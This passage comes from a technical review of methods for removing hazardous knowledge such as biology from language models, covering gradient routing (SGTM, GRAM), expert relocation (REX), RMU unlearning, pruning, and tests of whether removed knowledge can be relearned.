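Cloud and colleagues found no absorption when they tested DEMix on the forest stories. DEMix never uses its forest expert to predict unlabelled forest stories, so the general expert has to learn to predict them.

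### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The larger SGTM experiment used a model of 254 million weights trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, as identified by Wikipedia's topic classifier, made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for these articles. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered text. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while the strict filter also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

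They converted each model's prediction error into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that ordinary training on all the text would have reached the same error with 38% less compute. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
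| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Articles on medicine contain some biology, which the weak filter leaves in the data. SGTM apparently confined part of that biology to the removable parts, while the model still learned much of the medicine. The 38% penalty on the neighbouring subjects is still a large side effect, far larger than the weak filter's.

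The penalty on general topics was 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). SGTM compares less favourably with filtering than that suggests, because the compute saved by filtering was used to train the filtered models on more general text, and they outperformed ordinarily trained models. A developer with accurate labels would do better to filter. In the bilingual experiments, SGTM removed more than filtering did only when the labels missed some of the Spanish.

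SGTM could also let a developer release one version with biology and one without, but the settings that removed biology best did not produce a good full version. Even before deletion, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, presumably because so few weights were allowed to learn it. With looser masking, the penalty was 30% before deletion and still 88% afterwards.

### Relearning biology, and RMU for comparison

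To see whether the biology was gone or only hidden, Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on it and included a conventional unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Its developers published RMU in 2024 alongside the WMDP tests. RMU takes a finished model and scrambles the numbers that it computes for hazardous text, by minimising

L = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over general tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

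Here h(t) is the list of numbers that the model computes for token t at a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the original model's list, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push h(t) in that direction. The first term replaces the numbers for hazardous text with noise, the second keeps those for other text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms. RMU usually changes only a few layers, so the later layers may still hold the knowledge but no longer receive the input needed to use it.

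The table shows how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text as it would have seen in ordinary training. The baseline is the filtered models, which never trained on the labelled biology articles. SGTM removed the subject about as thoroughly as leaving those articles out of training did, whereas RMU mostly hid it.

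The SGTM model was also slightly worse at general topics, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM's general ability. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its error on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

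All these results measure how well small models predict text, not whether they can answer dangerous questions. Shilov and colleagues did not use WMDP because models this small would score too low for the results to mean anything. They also expect that users could get around SGTM, as they can with data filtering, by supplying the missing information in the prompt.

### GRAM: one removable module per subject

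Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), keeps a full-sized feed-forward block in each layer as a core and adds a small block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

y = E_core(h) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h),

where h is the input, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router. The label of the text decides which modules to use in training, and the developer decides which to switch on for each group of users.

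The core and the virology module predict virology text together. The module always trains on this text, but the core trains on it in only some batches (half in the main experiments). The core always trains on general text, and in a fifth of those batches a randomly chosen module is also on, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

Letting the core learn from half of the virology is a compromise that the developer can adjust. More sharing improves the model on permitted subjects but makes the removal less effective. Roland and colleagues measured this with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.7 on some text means that the model predicts it as well as an ordinary model did 70% of the way through training. In small models trained on children's stories, a core that never learned from the special topics scored 0.88 on topics whose module was on and 0.69 on topics whose module was off.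 A core that always learned from them scored 1.04 and 0.89.

The next table compares methods on the same stories, with four topics treated as removable. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
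| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM scored very close to filtering in every column. The removed topics still scored 0.77 because a story about aliens consists mostly of ordinary English, which the core has learned. DEMix scored lowest on removed topics only because it did badly at everything. It has no shared core, so each expert had to learn English from its own text, and four experts had very little text to learn from.

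The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, about 16 billion tokens of general text, and 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on the general text, the subjects it kept and the subjects it removed, and resisted retraining about as well. GRAM needed one training run to produce the five versions tested, while filtering needed five. Switching on all the modules did not hurt performance, so four modules give 16 combinations from a single model.

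A simpler method did equally well when every label was correct. It trains a model on the general text alone, then adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each subject. But performance generally fell when more than one adapter was active, and the method can only treat unlabelled text as general. When Roland and colleagues hid half the labels from models with 400 million weights, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Hiding half the labels is a severe test, but the result shows that absorption works on realistic text.

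GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed more as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general language from any text, whereas large ones also learn details found only in virology papers, so they lose more when those papers are left out. Larger models also resisted retraining better, but this is partly because every model relearned from the same amount of text, which was smaller relative to the larger models' training data. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined effort would recover some of the missing ability, even in filtered models.

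The GRAM paper measures only prediction error and doesn't establish whether later stages such as instruction training would preserve the separation. GRAM also doesn't produce a narrow model. About 99% of the text trains the core, so a model with every module off is still a generalist that lacks four named subjects. A developer who wanted a coding model without other knowledge would have to label every other subject and give each one a module, whereas EMO forms its groups of experts without labels.

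### REX: moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place before pretraining begins, so they can't be applied to an existing model. REX (relocating into removable experts) starts from a finished MoE model. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced it in October 2026 in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* and applied it to Qwen3.5-35B, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 26B, once for hazardous biology and once for cybersecurity.

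REX first adds eight new experts to every MoE layer. Each is a copy of an existing expert, chosen by how much more often the router picks that expert for hazardous text than for general text. For example, REX would choose an expert that serves 12% of biology tokens and 1% of general tokens over one that serves 30% and 28%, because the first difference is 11 points and the second is only 2. REX then scales down the original experts' weights to weaken their hazardous knowledge, halving them in the Qwen3.5 biology run.

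The model then trains on both kinds of text under masking rules like SGTM's. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the routers. General text can change only the original experts and the routers, and the routers cannot send it to a new expert. The original experts are therefore trained to work without the new ones, and the hazardous knowledge in them should fade because no hazardous text reinforces it. The attention heads and other shared parts stay frozen.

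Two extra penalties train the router to separate the text. Let z be the average share of the gate values that goes to the new experts. The mass loss is

a × max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and b × max(0, z − 0.02) on general text,

where a and b set the strengths and the thresholds are those for Qwen3.5. It pushes hazardous text towards the new experts and general text away from them. The rank loss applies to general text and is

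max(0, 0.1 − (s − n)),

where n is the router's highest score for any new expert and s is the lowest score that would get an original expert selected. If s is 2.00 and n is 1.95, the gap is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.05. If n falls to 1.80, the penalty disappears. This matters because the finished model has no mask to keep general text away from the new experts. After this training, the new experts received 65 to 76% of the gate values on biology text across the three models, up from 17 to 27%.

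The last two steps are excision, which deletes the new experts and their router entries, and cleanup, which applies RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers.

### How much each step removes

The table follows Qwen3.5 through the biology version of the process.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Relocated, new experts present | 81.8 | 80.4 |
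| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| RMU cleanup of the original, no relocation | 41.6 | 81.8 |

In the main result, removing the new experts from the cleaned model lowers WMDP-Bio accuracy by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%, and MMLU accuracy by 2.9 points. Compared with the original model, the whole process lowers WMDP-Bio by 50.8 points and MMLU by 5.2. The retained share on WMDP-Bio is 13%. Accuracy in MMLU's biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%.

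*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* concludes from the 48.4 points that the new experts store the hazardous knowledge. This is doubtful, because the model still scored 62.9% after the new experts were deleted but before cleanup. It had kept 65% of its above-chance score, so much of the knowledge must have been elsewhere. The new experts may instead work partly by letting text bypass the experts that RMU scrambled. RMU scrambles biology text in three early layers, and putting the new experts back lets most of that text avoid the scrambled experts and reach later layers that can still use it. Putting the new experts back in only those three layers would test this. If the score recovered, the bypass would explain most of the 48.4 points.

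The training settings also fit this explanation. In four of the six runs, including biology in Qwen3.5, the researchers kept the new experts fixed during relocation. These experts therefore remained slightly noisy copies of experts the model already had, and the hazardous text trained only the router. In those runs, the process only weakened the original experts and redirected the text.

Deleting the new experts does have a specific effect, however. It lowered Intern-S2's WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, whereas deleting the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9% on average.

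They also tested the parts of the relocation step on Intern-S2, which started at 83.4%. With every part in place, deletion lowered this to 64.3%. Deletion lowered it to 65.9% without the rule that keeps general text away from the new experts, and to 70.2% without the two router penalties. With gradient masking alone, the figure was 68.4%, so without the penalties, the rule for general text made deletion slightly less effective. These differences are modest, and each comes from a single run.

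Before any further training, RMU accounts for most of the drop in score. Applying it directly to the original Qwen3.5, without any new experts, lowers the score to 41.6% with a much smaller loss on MMLU. Relocation and deletion lower the score by only another 9 points, and their main benefit appears when training continues.

### Two ways to continue training

The researchers then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed. In the main test, they put the new experts back, trained the whole model, and then deleted the experts again. In an ablation, they trained the cleaned model without its new experts. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores before and after each kind of training, with RMU applied to the original model for comparison.

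| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| REX, new experts present during training | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |
| REX, new experts absent | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |

The main test concerns what a developer can do before release. While the new experts are present, the router keeps sending them text related to biology, so much of what the model relearns is stored in them and is removed when they are deleted. A company could therefore keep improving a full model in-house and delete the experts from each public version. On Qwen3.5, the public version would keep 31% of the original's above-chance score on WMDP-Bio, compared with 92% for a model treated with RMU.

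Training without the new experts is closer to what happens after release, because someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them. On Qwen3.5, the retained share rises to 65% in that case. The paper's argument for REX is that people routinely fine-tune open models after release, and for that concern the relevant figure is 63.0% rather than 42.8%.

These scores also suggest that further ordinary training undid the cleanup almost exactly in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 but left the effect of the deletion in place. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after deletion alone and 63.0% after cleanup and further training, while Intern-S2 scored 64.3% and 64.6%. Some of the cleanup survived in Gemma 4, which scored 70.2% after deletion alone and 55.7% at the end.

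Deletion still has some value for a developer who releases weights. When the researchers applied the same cleanup to the original Qwen3.5 and continued training, WMDP-Bio rose to 78.8%, about 16 points higher than with deletion. The benefit was less consistent for cybersecurity. Without their new experts, all three REX models ended at about 36%, while RMU models ended at 40.6% on Qwen3.5, 51.2% on Intern-S2 and 35.7% on Gemma 4, where REX had no advantage.

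Neither test deliberately retrained the model on the removed subject, whereas the SGTM and GRAM experiments did. For REX, nobody has measured how much biology text would restore the original score, or compared that amount with what a filtered model of the same size would need. Training without life-science material already recovered between half and two-thirds of the WMDP-Bio points that REX had removed, so training on biology would probably recover more.

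## Retraining pruned models to regrow what was removed

Further training brought back much of the biology that REX had removed, even though the training data contained no life science. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) had earlier found a similar recovery in much smaller models. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, they deleted the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, retrained the models and tracked where the ability reappeared.

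### Place names in three small models

Lo and colleagues used DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion weights, but their results cover only 12 layers, which matches the smallest version, with about 124 million. They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the training data) to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then scored each neuron by

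score = | average output on place names − average output on other words |

and deleted the top-scoring half of all the neurons. Finally, they retrained the models on the labelling task. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses names or labels them wrongly. The second column comes from a single run and covers place names only, while the others average three runs and cover all names.

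| Stage | DistilBERT, all names | DistilBERT, place names | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability and regained most of it within two epochs. The DistilGPT2 result is less convincing because deleting its place-name neurons did less harm than deleting random ones, so the neurons chosen by score were probably not the ones the model relied on.

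The ability partly moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most specific to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. Some of this shift is automatic, because pruning deleted more neurons from the last layer than from any other. Changes in individual neurons are better evidence that the remaining neurons relearned place names. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded to "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two epochs, the words it responded to most strongly included "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" alongside "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons like this one were primed to relearn place names because they already responded to something similar, but call the link tentative.

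Retraining used the same labelled data as the original fine-tuning, and the models relearned the task in two epochs, hardly quicker than the three it had taken originally. The fast recovery therefore does not show that the skill had survived pruning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) cites the study as evidence that models can quickly relearn hazardous knowledge, but a result about labelling names in such small models is weak support for that claim.

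### Where a returning ability comes from

If pruning a model for coding lowers its chemistry score almost to the level of guessing, and retraining then raises the score again, the recovery could have several explanations. Some chemistry knowledge may have survived in the remaining neurons or experts, so that retraining only had to reconnect it. The knowledge may instead be gone, but the model may have kept enough physics, biology and arithmetic to relearn chemistry easily. Or the retraining text may have taught the model chemistry.

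Whether the model's knowledge of chemistry survived pruning or was learned from new text matters little to someone who wants to misuse the model, but it matters a lot to the developer. If the knowledge survived, pruning more of the model, or choosing better what to prune, might remove it. If the model learned it from new text, no pruning would have prevented that unless it left the model unable to learn.

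### Retraining on unrelated data

Retraining the model on text without chemistry is one way to rule out new information as the reason its chemistry score rises. If the score still rises, the knowledge must have been in the remaining weights. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) states the necessary assumption that the retraining data give no direct information about the test questions.

Unlearned models often fail this test. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite a model whose score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after RMU. The score rose to 62.4% after very brief retraining on material the model was meant to keep, which took the retained share from 12% to 95%.

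Retraining only the routers of an MoE model is a stricter version of this test because, as *GEAR²* (2026) points out, it cannot restore the outputs of the deleted experts.

A score that stays low after retraining is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Retraining on cookery text, for example, may never use the damaged parts of the model needed for chemistry, so chemistry knowledge could remain without showing up in the score.

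### Training on some facts and testing others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on the removed subject itself but tested them on different facts. They chose facts that are nearly independent of each other, so that knowing the year of one event, for example, does not reveal the year of another. After the model had unlearned all the facts, they retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. If the model could then recall the second group too, those facts must still have been in its weights.

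They mostly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, none of which deletes parts of the model. Their measure was

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts) / (original model's accuracy on the same facts),

with both models retrained in the same way. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so the retained share would be somewhat lower.

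The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, those models must have scored below 35% on the held-out birthdays, close to the 31.2% scored by a model that had never learned any of them. Facts from a recent fine-tuning run are evidently easier to remove than facts from pretraining. This is another reason for caution about the place-name experiment, which also targeted a skill learned in fine-tuning.

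Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, and retraining the model on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

It is less clear how well this test would work on a pruned model. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) discusses evidence that fine-tuning methods add shallow mechanisms that suppress certain answers. If one such mechanism hides a whole subject, retraining on a few facts from that subject can switch the mechanism off for all of its facts. When Qian and colleagues built separate mechanisms for different groups of facts, retraining on one group recovered less of the rest.

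Pruning adds no suppressing mechanism that later training could reverse. However, it can damage something every chemistry answer needs, such as the routing of chemical terms, and retraining on some chemistry could repair that for all of chemistry. If pruning instead damaged each fact separately, the facts left out of retraining might stay lost even though parts of them survived. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method has the same weakness for knowledge hidden in many separate places. They also note that it can't easily test skills such as coding, because practising some programming problems helps with the others.

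### Comparing with a model that never learned the subject

Retraining can raise a score even when there is nothing to recover. Feng and colleagues used a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictional authors, written after Phi-1.5 was released, so the model had no prior knowledge of these authors to recover. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. They attribute the gain to accidental patterns that the questions share.

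A model that never learned the subject shows how much of a gain comes from such patterns and from related skills. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses such a model as the ideal for unlearning. It should not recover the target data from harmless text, so an unlearned model should not either. In the SGTM experiments, the filtered models served as this baseline.

For a pruned model, the comparison model should also be pruned. An unpruned one might learn chemistry faster just because it is larger, which would make the pruned model seem to have lost more chemistry than it has. *PruneForget* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses a model trained from scratch and then pruned as its standard. Its results suggest why this matters, since a pruned network reached 89.15% accuracy when the researchers reset its weights and trained it again, against 93.01% for one that kept its inherited weights.

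The main obstacle to this test is its cost, because the developer of a large model would have to pretrain a second one without the subject. Testing a pair of small models could show whether a pruning method works in principle, but not whether it worked on the model the developer plans to release.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer prunes a general model for coding and wants to know whether the pruning removed its knowledge of chemistry. A comparison model was trained the same way but without chemistry, then given the same pruning. The developer retrains one copy of each model on history text and another on half of a list of independent chemistry facts. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions.

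| Retraining | Pruned model, facts in the chemistry text | Pruned model, held-out facts | Comparison model, facts in the chemistry text | Comparison model, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| History | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Chemistry | 80% | 60% | 70% | 40% |

Retraining on history text raises the pruned model's chemistry score by 10 points and leaves the comparison model's unchanged. Some chemistry knowledge therefore survived pruning, and repairing the model's general ability was enough to make that knowledge usable.

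After chemistry retraining, the pruned model gains 50 points on the facts in the retraining data. It scores 20 points lower on held-out facts, so about 20 of the 50 points come from new information. The comparison model gains 10 points on held-out facts it was never taught, which must come from related skills or from patterns in the questions. The remaining 20 points, the difference between the pruned model's 60% and the comparison model's 40% on held-out facts, come from chemistry that the pruning did not remove.

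This division is only approximate because the sources can reinforce each other. Chemistry knowledge that survived pruning, for example, may help the model learn more chemistry. But a developer who saw only the rise from 30% to 80% could not tell whether pruning had removed nearly all of that knowledge or almost none of it.

### When recovery training repairs too much

Recovery training is hard to confine to the wanted skill, because coding and chemistry may have failed for the same reason.

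Salim and colleagues found direct signs of such shared damage in pruned Llama models. After they removed half the structure, 27% of answers to school mathematics problems were highly repetitive or stuck in a loop, compared with 0.3% for the full model. On an instruction-following test, the share was between 50% and 70%, whichever text they had used to choose what to delete. Repairing this damage should raise scores in the unwanted subjects too.

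When pruned models were retrained, general instruction data, alone or mixed with mathematics data, restored more ability than mathematics data alone, including slightly more on the mathematics test. The data that best restores the wanted skill may therefore also be the most likely to restore other skills.

The gains from retraining were small. When Salim and colleagues used mathematics data both to choose which half of the model's structure to delete and to retrain it, retraining raised the mathematics score from 19.6% to 20.9% and the score on general knowledge and science questions from 29.5% to 29.8%.

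Jha measured a larger recovery in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after deleting three quarters of its experts. Jha trained the pruned model on 1,863 of the original model's answers to the calibration prompts. This training left the remaining experts frozen and changed only the routers and small add-ons to the shared parts, which together made up 0.86% of the model's weights.

| Measure | Full model | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
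|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 0.890 | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.772 | 0.659 | 0.685 |
| Perplexity on code | 5.38 | 5.45 | 4.85 |
| Perplexity on general conversation | 5.20 | 30.9 | 9.4 |

Retraining recovered about half of the performance lost on HumanEval+ and a quarter of that lost on MBPP+. Although it was meant to repair a coding model, it also recovered two-thirds of what was lost on general conversation, measured by prediction error, and so undid much of the model's narrowing.

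About 30% of the prompts were general conversation, so new information could explain some of that rebound. The model may also have learned the style of the original model's answers, which would lower perplexity without restoring any knowledge of history or medicine. Retraining one copy on only code and another on the mixture, then testing the knowledge of both, would separate these explanations. If general knowledge returned even in the code-only copy, the developer could not prevent its return by filtering the recovery data alone.

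Jha also reports that recovery runs twice appeared to have no effect because the software had tested the model without its new weights. This mistake could easily make an ability look permanently removed, so researchers should check that the weights changed before reporting that retraining failed to restore it.

Retraining also restored at least part of the unwanted ability in some of the toy networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned and in the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned.

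The amount of recovery training varies widely. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) cites work by Hyeon and Do in which a short fine-tune of the whole model recovered about a third of the loss from pruning or merging experts. *GEAR²* notes that recovery often takes hundreds of billions of tokens, which approaches the cost of training the model again. Training on that much text from every subject would probably restore most of what pruning had removed. A developer who wanted to keep the model narrow would have to filter the text as carefully as for a new model.

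### Filling the gaps with copies of useful experts

A developer could also fill the space left by deleted experts with more capacity for the wanted domain. *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) does this with a method called UMoE. It uses REAP scores on text from the target domain to delete half the experts in each layer, then "regrows" the layer to its original size by copying each remaining expert once, without restoring the deleted ones.

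An exact copy would be of little use, because two identical experts with identical router entries would receive the same training signal and stay identical. UMoE therefore adds separate random noise to the original and the copy:

W′ = W + 0.05 × s × ε,

where W is a weight, s is the typical spread of the weights in its group, and ε is a random number drawn from a standard bell curve. For example, if s is 0.02, the noise is typically about 0.001, so a weight of 0.100 might become 0.101 in one expert and 0.099 in the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on the target domain then lets the pair grow apart.

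Li and Liu compared UMoE with fine-tuning the original model on the same data. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, with a separately trained model for each domain.

| Test | Fine-tuning alone | UMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics competitions (average) | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 61.4 | 64.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 16.2 | 22.2 |

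The noise has to go on both experts in a pair. When Li and Liu added it only to the copy, the router used the copies less and less during training. In a run with half as much mathematics data, the copy-only version averaged 33.6, compared with 37.9 for fine-tuning alone and 43.0 for the full method.

They also deleted half the experts from the finished mathematics models. The UMoE model lost 5.0 points, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning lost only 0.1. Fine-tuning a general model on mathematics had therefore left half its experts contributing almost nothing to mathematics. The least useful half had received about 26% of the routing on mathematical text before fine-tuning and about 42% afterwards.

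Those spare experts may still hold knowledge of other subjects, which would make UMoE attractive for narrowing. It removes them and uses their place for the wanted domain, so the model gets better in that domain instead of being damaged. However, UMoE saves no memory, and Li and Liu report tests only from the domain the model was trained for. Those tests don't show whether the model lost most of its knowledge of history and chemistry or kept much of it in the attention heads and the surviving experts.

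Comparing their two sets of models would be a good test of whether deletion removes knowledge beyond what fine-tuning makes a model forget. Both sets were fine-tuned on the same data, but only the UMoE models lost half their original experts. If the UMoE models scored much lower on history and also needed much more history text to relearn it, deletion would have removed knowledge that fine-tuning alone leaves in place.
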